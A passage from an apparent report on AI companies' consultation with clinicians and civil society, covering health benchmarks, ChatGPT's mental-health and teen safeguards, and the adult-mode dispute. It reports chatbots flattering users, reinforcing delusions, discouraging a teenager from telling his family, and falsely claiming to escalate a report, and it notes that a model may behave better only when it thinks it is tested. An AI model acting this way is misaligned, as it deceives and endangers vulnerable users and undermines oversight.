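The first answer loses four points for a real fault, since a girl can be safe right now and still be planning to kill herself. But the psychologist could fix it with one question. She would never approve the second answer, because its last sentence tells a girl who feels invisible to hide her distress from her parents. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that ChatGPT did something similar when it discouraged Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who later took his own life, from telling his family what he intended.

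The team can add a fourth criterion that subtracts ten points for discouraging her from telling her parents, which lowers the second answer's score to zero. The criterion needs an exception, because if a parent is hurting her, it may be right to steer her towards another adult. The team would never have thought of this criterion without reading the answer, so advisers should see some of the highest-scoring answers as well as the criteria.

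### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI turned physicians' judgements into a test on a much larger scale with HealthBench, released in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. The test has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria. According to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation.

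Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's evaluation data. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that by April 2025 two earlier models, GPT-4.1 and o3, matched or beat physicians' written answers. Doctors don't normally answer patients in chat form, though, so the result doesn't show that the models would have treated those patients better.

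Researchers still use HealthBench, but OpenAI launched a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026 alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free tool for doctors. The new test covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and OpenAI's model beat physicians on it too, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* from Becker's Physician Leadership.

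Other researchers have tried to fix particular weaknesses in this kind of test. *LiveMedBench* (2026) keeps adding new cases, and 38 models did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. Tests like HealthBench mainly measure how many criteria an answer meets on average, so an answer can make up for one dangerous omission by getting several minor things right. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, therefore uses thresholds set with physicians' help.

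Criteria can also miss serious mistakes, which is a more basic problem. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to HealthBench questions and inserted a single medical error, such as a wrong dose, into each. Doctors and other clinical reviewers read a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. An AI model then scored the original and altered answers against the physicians' criteria.

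The two versions most often tied. HealthBench got 0.599 on a measure where 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the two versions and 1 means it always scores the original higher. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in the HealthBench sample. The criteria worked best for mistakes that physicians could foresee, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait and see. They worked badly for wrong doses, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance.

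Farrow and colleagues also tried looking up each claim in outside sources. On answers where the scores had tied, this caught roughly 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, because nobody had checked the originals for errors. Such a tool could help a company choose which answers a clinician should read, but it would be too unreliable to replace the clinician.

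### Measuring the October update

OpenAI worked with its clinicians to build similar tests for mental health. It measured the October update in three ways: by estimating how often real conversations went wrong, by asking clinicians to compare answers from different models, and by running automated tests on difficult conversations. These are the results:

| Area | Fewer undesired answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August to October |
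|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the company estimated from real use. This is slightly surprising, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model that outside testers considered less safe than GPT-5. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations, or the company's software may have applied a looser standard, but the published figures don't show which.

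OpenAI also doesn't say in its account whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer, whereas Jafari and colleagues made sure their psychiatrists did not know. Some of OpenAI's clinicians may have written ideal answers for training. If so, they would naturally approve of a model that had learned to write like them.

The headline reduction of 65% to 80% is given without a starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The difference matters because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If ChatGPT gave bad answers to even 1% of those people, that would be 12,000 people a week.

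The automated tests used conversations that existing models had handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests are therefore deliberately hard and that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. Testing a model on its known weaknesses is sensible, but the results mainly show whether the company fixed mistakes it had already found. AI models also graded the responses, so the tests may share the blind spots that Farrow and colleagues found in HealthBench.

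The scores also depended on the version of the test. In October OpenAI reported that the update had raised the share of acceptable answers to people expressing an intent to harm themselves from 87.4% to 93.3%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two models. Both got 89.3%, so the improvement had disappeared, though the October model still scored much higher on requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI had warned that its measurements would change over time, but a company that reports progress should rerun the old test as well as the new one, or explain why the results differ.

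None of these tests measured what happened to the users. A clinician can judge that an answer is kind and sensible without knowing whether the person then called a friend or a crisis line. Finding out would take a carefully supervised study with people who agreed to take part, and outside researchers would be better placed than OpenAI to report the result.

### Deciding whether to launch

A good test can still fail to influence a launch. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in 2022, but OpenAI did not yet have one in April 2025, when it was choosing between versions of an update to GPT-4o. Users preferred a version called HH and came back to it more often. The company's own Model Behavior team thought that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures than to the team's judgement, which was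 not backed by a score or threshold, and released HH on 25 April. It withdrew the update within days after loud complaints.

Advice can also stall because nobody has to decide on it. OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this led to the idea of encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. The safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of serious harm.

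The doubts about the study were reasonable, since unhappiness may lead people to use ChatGPT more. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so the company could have tried one without waiting for better evidence. If somebody had been responsible for accepting or rejecting the idea by a set date, they would at least have had to weigh both points.

After the October update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. On 12 November it launched GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored 88.3% on the mental health test, down from 94.4% for the October model, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. OpenAI called both changes slight, but the share of unacceptable answers roughly doubled on the mental health test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

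There was a case for launching the new model, which still did better than the August model on both tests. Those tests deliberately use extreme conversations. Early measurements with real users suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, but both were too uncertain to be conclusive. OpenAI promised to keep investigating. Its published account gives no minimum score, so outsiders can't tell whether the results met limits set beforehand. The account also doesn't mention asking the clinicians whether they would accept the lower scores.

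OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI took account of users who missed GPT-4o's warmth. This doesn't prove that anyone overruled the clinicians. But a warmer chatbot may be easier to become dependent on, even if it may be pleasant for most people. A company under pressure to grow shouldn't leave that trade-off to its product team alone.

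It would help if companies required each new model to do at least as well as the current one on every test of serious harm, allowing for chance, unless a named executive signs a written exception. The clinicians who helped write the test should receive a copy of the exception before the launch. A company could still release a model like GPT-5.1 Instant, but someone would have to explain why its lower scores were acceptable.

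### What happened after the launch

Outside testers broadly agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab and also worked on the study by Jafari and colleagues, praised GPT-5 for giving advice suited to a person's symptoms. But it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found a significant improvement, though GPT-5 was still weak when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

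That same month, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in its own test of long conversations. Both results can be right, because the tests used different conversations and "long" has no fixed meaning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab show one way to build a tougher test. They started with 18 reported cases of serious harm and wrote 2,160 variations in which the simulated user gradually got worse. But their AI grader judged each answer without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed harm that built up slowly.

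Evidence on the later models is less encouraging. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that 12% of GPT-5's answers on self-harm and suicide were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. It also found that Ash, a rival mental health chatbot, gave harmful answers only 0.4% of the time, so it matters whether the study's researchers have an interest in Ash. Such an interest would give them little reason to favor one OpenAI model over another, though, and OpenAI's own tests also showed a decline between October and November. The two sources may have tested different versions of GPT-5, so neither fully confirms the other.

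OpenAI continued its work on long conversations in February, when *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May it introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use for a limited time in serious cases. This real feature is similar to the invented memory feature but much narrower. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists from the network helped the company decide when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation was relevant, and how long the model should consider it.

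Those specific decisions show where the advice entered the product, but the results are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that safe answers in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", which could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for accuracy. A wrong note could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal who isn't, so clinicians could usefully examine the least accurate notes.

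Monitoring real conversations is difficult because the dangerous ones are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 1,000 in every 10 million. Software that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would find 900 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to read about 12 flagged messages to find one real case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

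Detecting a problem is also useless if nobody acts on it. Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in 2025 believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed more than a million words of the conversations. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). When Brooks tried to report the problem through the chatbot, it falsely told him that it would pass the conversation to OpenAI for review. A company should therefore publish how many serious alerts it gets, how many a person reads and how quickly, and let an independent evaluator check a sample.

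### Parental controls

Advice can also shape a product's features, as it did with the parental controls that ChatGPT got in September 2025. OpenAI writes that the people who later formed its well-being council helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of the alerts, which the company wanted to sound caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family.

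This account of useful advice is believable. A parent who gets a frightening alert may burst into the teenager's room and shout, and a psychologist can help a company write one that doesn't provoke that. But OpenAI didn't publish the earlier wording or explain which controls it gave higher priority, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the advice made. It could have published a draft alert beside the final one without revealing anything confidential.

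The wording of an alert also matters only if the alert reaches a parent in time. Suppose half of the teenagers at risk have accounts linked to a parent's, the software recognises the danger in 70% of those cases, and 90% of the alerts arrive in time. Parents would then be alerted in time about 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or roughly 32%, of the teenagers at risk. Better wording may change what those parents do, but it doesn't help the other 68% of teenagers.

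In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported failures of this kind. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media's tests found promised protections weren't working. The advisers may have done their part well. A company that asks experts how an alert should sound should also ask them which situations should trigger one, and then have outsiders test the whole alert process with trial accounts. The same applies to the alerts for adults that OpenAI planned with its council and physicians in February 2026, which go to a contact the user has chosen.

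### A reminder for Claude

Sometimes advice gives a company an idea to test. In 2026 Anthropic discussed how good character forms with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes one session in which scholars who work on neuroscience and character kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. One example was a mentor someone can turn to when under pressure to act against their values.

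To test whether something similar would work for a model, Anthropic's staff gave Claude a tool that it could call mid-task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude called it just before actions with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour was markedly less common in several of the company's internal tests.

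Anthropic published no figures, so readers can't tell how large a drop in bad actions "markedly" means. It also hadn't worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. The company planned to share more results soon, but no follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The company could test the two explanations by running the same tasks in several versions. In one, the tool would return the reminder, and in another it would return an irrelevant text of the same length, such as a description of a bridge. If the irrelevant text worked just as well, the pause would explain the improvement. A third version could put the reminder in Claude's original instructions, without any pause. The researchers should also check whether the reminder made Claude more likely to recognise that it was in a test, because it might then behave better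 only while it thought somebody was watching. Without these comparisons, a company copying the tool wouldn't know whether to write better reminders or just make its model pause before acting.

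## Working with civil society and affected groups

A psychiatrist can help a company decide how its chatbot should answer a distressed teenager, but does not represent teenagers or their parents. To learn their views, companies consult civil society organisations and sometimes the people a product affects.

### How they differ from specialists

A specialist mainly owes the company her honest judgement. A child-safety charity also answers to its members, who want it to win changes, and to its funders, who may withdraw their support if it seems too close to industry. When its staff say that a chatbot shouldn't remember what a 13-year-old told it, they are partly reporting what they know about children and partly stating what they think children are entitled to. The company can test the first claim with a study, but must decide whether to accept the second.

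These groups may also need to criticise the company in public. A psychiatrist can do her job while keeping her advice confidential, but a campaigning group has no vote at the company, so it gives up most of its influence if it promises not to speak publicly.

Groups that care about the same people can want opposite things. A child-safety charity may want a company's chatbot to alert parents when a teenager mentions self-harm. A digital-rights group may object to the company scanning private conversations and passing them on, and teenagers may say that they would stop talking to the chatbot. If the company consults only one of these groups, its choice of group largely determines the advice it gets.

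### The terms of an invitation

The hypothetical company with the memory feature should therefore invite a group that wants more monitoring, a group that wants less, and some teenagers. It should ask each organisation whom it represents and who funds it. At least one of the organisations should have criticised the company before, because a past critic will probably object again and it is better to hear the objection early.

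The best time to ask affected groups is before the company decides whether the chatbot will remember anything about health, because after that they can only comment on details.

As with the youth council, the company should offer to pay everyone the same published rate. A charity with three employees that spends five working days on a consultation gives up a third of its staff time for a week. The company should not restrict what the groups say later, and should let them decline the money if they fear it would make them look bought.

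The written terms could be short:

> The Group may criticise the Company publicly at any time, including on the matters discussed here. The Group will keep unreleased features confidential until launch or for six months, whichever is sooner. The Company will not use the Group's name to promote a product. Within 30 days of its decision, the Company will tell the Group what it changed, what it did not change and why. The Group may publish this answer.

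The last two sentences matter because people who never hear what became of their advice have little reason to give any more.

### What AI companies were doing in 2022

Few AI companies worked this way when Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) studied the practice in *Going public*. The researchers, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies, interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside specialists. The researchers found them through their own contacts, recommendations and people's known interest in the subject, so the sample probably over-represented the companies' keenest supporters of public participation.

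Interviewees had used or seen a wide range of methods, including workshops, surveys, crowdsourcing, designing products with users, and citizens' juries, in which a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and deliberates. But companies used them piecemeal. The work was expensive and scattered across teams, staff worried about exploiting participants, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. It was also hard to know whom to ask about a general-purpose system, since almost anyone might use it. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

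These findings are now four years old, and the industry has changed a lot since. A company can't easily consult everyone a language model affects, but knowing whom to ask is much easier for a single feature. For example, it can find teenagers who would use a chatbot with memory.

*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies how "brokers", the people who arrange participation, manage the imbalance of power and information between data scientists and the people who will use a system. A youth organisation could be the broker for the memory feature, since teenagers may speak more freely to a youth worker they know than to the company's staff.

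### Participation-washing and the case for limited consultation

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair but gives them little influence. They saw the same habit in other fields. For example, when cities require workshops before they approve a building project, planners may hold them and ignore what residents say.

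Sloane and colleagues describe three forms of participation. In participation as work, people label images or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This can produce training data, and people often do it without pay or consent. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that such a partnership lets communities help decide whether to build a model at all. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies under pressure to profit and expand can offer this kind of partnership.

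However, even a limited consultation can catch mistakes. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American companies involved office workers in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, though the workers were very unlikely to gain any power. If one teenager in five would notice that a chatbot's reminder about self-harm pops up where classmates can read it, a session with ten teenagers has an 89% chance of including at least one who would.

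That session would be well worth holding, but it wouldn't entitle the company to announce that teenagers support the feature. The criticism is strongest when a company fixes a few details and then claims public approval for the whole product. Even short projects can use Sloane and colleagues' advice to get people's consent, pay them, and design the consultation for the place where they will use the product. Teenagers in San Francisco, for example, may not spot problems the product would cause in Lagos.

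### Common Sense Media and OpenAI as partners and opponents

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, has both worked with OpenAI and criticised it for almost three years. In January 2024 it announced a partnership to produce AI guidelines, educational materials and a selection of family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's store (Common Sense Media, 2024). Common Sense Media says the partnership's first product was a free training course for teachers.

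Each side still opposed the other during the partnership. OpenAI's lobbyists fought a California bill on children's chatbots that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and the governor vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. That month, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk".

OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each prepared a ballot measure on the subject. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's mostly reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the text, which would require age checks, alerts to parents and independent safety audits.

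Other civil society organisations were unhappy with the compromise. EPIC (2026), a digital-rights group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, which the coalition thought too narrow and likely to limit families' ability to sue. One critic told LAist that a voter-approved law would be hard to strengthen because later changes would need two-thirds of the legislature. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation, reports that some groups had also backed a coalition promoting the measure without knowing that OpenAI funded it. Child-safety groups can't make an informed decision about joining a campaign if the invitation doesn't name its main sponsor.

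In May 2026 Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products that children use. Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders and barred funders' current employees from the institute's board of advisers.

The institute therefore had a financial tie to OpenAI when the company launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, a set of protections and learning tools that ChatGPT turns on for users known or suspected to be 13 to 17. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute welcomed the idea of a separate experience for teenagers but said it would test the product before anyone put real trust in it. Ten days after the launch, OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor in support of a new bill on children's chatbots, citing its work on the joint measure and ChatGPT for Teens.

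### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the tests after the launch. It published the results on 7 October in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Altogether its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. ChatGPT answered those 201 as follows on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

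| What the answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused openly romantic or sexual role-play and generally didn't help with self-harm or disordered eating. The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of its advice was sound, and it referred teenagers to trusted adults more often than before.

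But after the launch, ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in 26% of the cases where the psychiatrists wanted one. On depression, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Meanwhile, ChatGPT gave crisis resources in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them. Before the launch, virtually all its answers to the 201 prompts included a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards 13% did.

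The comparison has limits, which the institute mostly discloses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the institute didn't calculate how consistently its testers scored the answers. The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. Even so, 74% is well below the 95% the institute requires for severe harms.

The parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the crisis from the first few messages. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

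Over weeks of broader testing, the institute received four alerts. Of the two that came before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation. The institute suspects that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations. If so, parents might not be alerted when a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework mentions suicide for the first time.

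Other controls were easy to avoid. Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to guide students through homework instead of doing it for them. A teenager could get around this by deleting the tag "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. Testers also spent seven days posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged that a user was 13 but never turned on the teenage protections.

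The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejected the findings, saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). When the institute showed OpenAI a draft, the company said that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can reach a parent. The institute checked its records and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. Some failures came well after that window, according to the institute's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026).

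The institute should have published how many accounts were past the three-hour mark. If the alert system worked half the time, the chance that all of those accounts would produce no alerts would be 3% with five accounts but 25% with two. OpenAI's objection also can't explain the results on the older account, which produced only two alerts after the launch although the psychiatrists had marked 251 of its prompts as needing a crisis resource. The system may be designed not to repeat an alert, but then parents need to know that one email could be the only warning they get.

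On the other points, OpenAI gave its fullest answers to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*. OpenAI said its age prediction can take up to two weeks because it deliberately relies on several signals, so a seven-day test was too short to show that it never works. But a 13-year-old could then spend those two weeks with weaker protections than OpenAI advertises for teenagers. OpenAI also said its own larger data showed that more hotline information reached users under 18 during the period. That total could have risen because more teenagers were in distress, so OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT gave a hotline when one was needed.

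Teenagers can leave Study Hours, and OpenAI told Fried that it made them flexible on purpose, after consulting education experts and teenagers. Their advice may have been good, since a student who feels trapped may open another chatbot. But parents set the hours, and a parents' group would probably have warned OpenAI that many parents expected a lock. OpenAI could have kept the flexibility and explained it on the settings page.

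### Cooperating while testing independently

Common Sense Media took money from OpenAI's foundation and campaigned alongside the company, but still gave OpenAI's product the worst possible rating. This is good evidence that a group can cooperate with a company and still criticize it, though nobody can tell whether the report would have been harsher without the ties. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out terms that helped. The institute asks companies for information, finishes the test whether or not they reply, and shows them the findings before publication. Companies can correct factual errors but can't approve or edit the text.

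The draft review worked well here. It revealed the three-hour delay, which parents needed to know about, and OpenAI has since added it to a help page. But the institute learned of the delay only after it had finished testing. Its partnership with OpenAI had covered teaching materials and legislation, but apparently not technical help with tests. If a company trusts a group enough to back a law the group wrote, it could at least give the group's testers an engineer to contact.

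Common Sense Media has its own interests. It wrote a measure, which OpenAI backed, that would require independent audits, and its institute does similar work. Its alliance with OpenAI also put it at odds with other child-safety groups. A company should keep grants, joint campaigns and testing in separate agreements, so that a group can end one without losing the others. It also shouldn't assume that the group it knows best speaks for the rest.

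### When a group leaves

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 from the Partnership on AI, a body that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and civil society. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had a shrinking role there, and that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

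This was one organisation's judgement, and other non-profits stayed. But Access Now was sensible to ask what the meetings had achieved that a lawsuit, a campaign or a complaint to a regulator wouldn't have, because time staff spend in a working group is time they can't spend on those. A group could write down at the start what it hopes to change and decide after a year whether to continue. The company should want to know what the meetings achieve too, because a public resignation is a damaging way to learn that participants felt ignored.

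### Criticism from outside

A company can also learn from people it didn't consult. When Anthropic published Claude's constitution, it said it hoped an external community would arise to critique such documents. The Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who work on the safety of online platforms, responded with two posts. In the second, *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues examined whom Anthropic had consulted. They found 17 outside reviewers in Anthropic's credits, though the constitution's acknowledgments don't name them. As far as they could tell from public profiles, almost all the reviewers were men, all lived in the United States or Europe, and none was a human rights expert.

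Wimmer and colleagues admit that public profiles are a rough guide to people's backgrounds. Their complaint about missing expertise is stronger because it concerns the constitution's wording. They point out that the constitution relies on words such as "harm" and "ethical" without defining them, and suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration wouldn't settle every case, since rights such as privacy and safety can conflict, but a human rights lawyer could have told Anthropic where its wording was vague.

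They also object to Anthropic's comparison of Claude to an experienced professional whom people trust to use judgement, because a professional can lose her licence or be sued and Claude can't. This is a good argument for holding Anthropic accountable for what Claude does, and it doesn't depend on their weaker claim that language models merely predict the next word and don't really reason.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the critique publicly. Its conversations with religious and cross-cultural groups brought in a wider range of people, but they were not a reply to the points about human rights. Companies can't answer every blog post, but since Anthropic asked for criticism, it could publish a yearly list of the main objections and say which ones it accepts.

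### Asking the general public

Organised groups can't show what most people think, so companies sometimes ask the public directly. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries, part of a project it called collective alignment. Participants ranked four possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company looked at where the two rankings differed.

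OpenAI found that people mostly agreed with its rules. It adopted some changes, largely to make existing rules clearer, and disclosed some that it did not adopt. Participants were open to letting ChatGPT write erotica for consenting adults, which the company accepted in principle but wanted more time to develop. They also favoured allowing political material tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because it could enable individually targeted persuasion on a huge scale.

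OpenAI was right to publish the rejected ideas, because outsiders can see where it overruled the public and argue with its reasons. But the sample was too small to show much about any one country. If the participants were evenly spread, there were about 53 per country, and even a random sample of that size can be off by 13 percentage points either way. OpenAI also wrote the questions, so participants who objected to something else about ChatGPT had no matching answer to rank.

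## Handling disagreement between advisers and the company

OpenAI had a serious dispute with its own advisers over its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. People in the company's public survey had been open to the idea, but the advisers opposed it. OpenAI said it would go ahead, then halted the plan two months later.

### The announcement of adult mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI named the eight members of its well-being council. Hours later Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had restricted the chatbot heavily to protect people with mental health problems, making it less useful and enjoyable for many others, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. He thought the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

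Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said Altman's announcement was an unplanned remark that surprised the company's public relations team. The council had met in person the week before. OpenAI wrote that the council's early discussions had been about what well-being consists of and how ChatGPT might support it, and didn't mention erotica. Yet the company had asked the council to help define healthy interactions with AI "for all ages", and erotica on ChatGPT falls squarely within that job.

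There was a decent case for the plan. Altman answered critics such as the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation by comparing it to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). Psychologists have no special authority over what adults may read. But whether people become dependent on a chatbot that flirts with them is partly a factual question, and several members of the council had spent their careers studying such questions.

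Altman also changed what the advisers could usefully say when he announced a date in a public post. They could have discussed whether to build the feature before then, but any later advice against it was advice to break a promise.

### The council objects

OpenAI moved the launch of ChatGPT's erotic mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in January it briefed its wellbeing council on its progress. The members unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on the chatbot emotionally, and that minors would get around the protections. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, feared that the result would be a "sexy suicide coach". By then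 OpenAI had told the council that it planned to go ahead anyway.

This account comes from a newspaper's sources because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the council's advice or any written response to it. The Decoder writes once that the members voted and elsewhere that they pushed back, so there may not have been a formal vote. Outsiders also can't tell whether the council opposed any erotic mode or would have accepted one with strict identity checks.

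The two objections call for different answers. OpenAI could do something about minors. It planned to rely mainly on software that guesses a user's age from behaviour, which had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the software would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Many of them, though not all, would have asked for erotica.

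OpenAI replied that its error rate was within the normal range for the industry, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Even if so, a normal error rate can be too high for a particular use. A company can reduce the error by treating everyone it is unsure about as a minor, but it must then ask more adults to prove their age. If this had cut the rate from 12% to 2%, two million minors would still have passed as adults.

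Better age checks would not have addressed the first objection, because a lonely 40-year-old whom OpenAI correctly classified as an adult could still become dependent on a chatbot.

Staff had similar worries, and some warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and people giving up real relationships. TechRadar, citing the Journal, reports that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job in January, soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but other employees may well have become more careful about objecting. That makes the views of people outside the company more valuable, because OpenAI can't fire them from their main jobs.

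### The postponement and the halt

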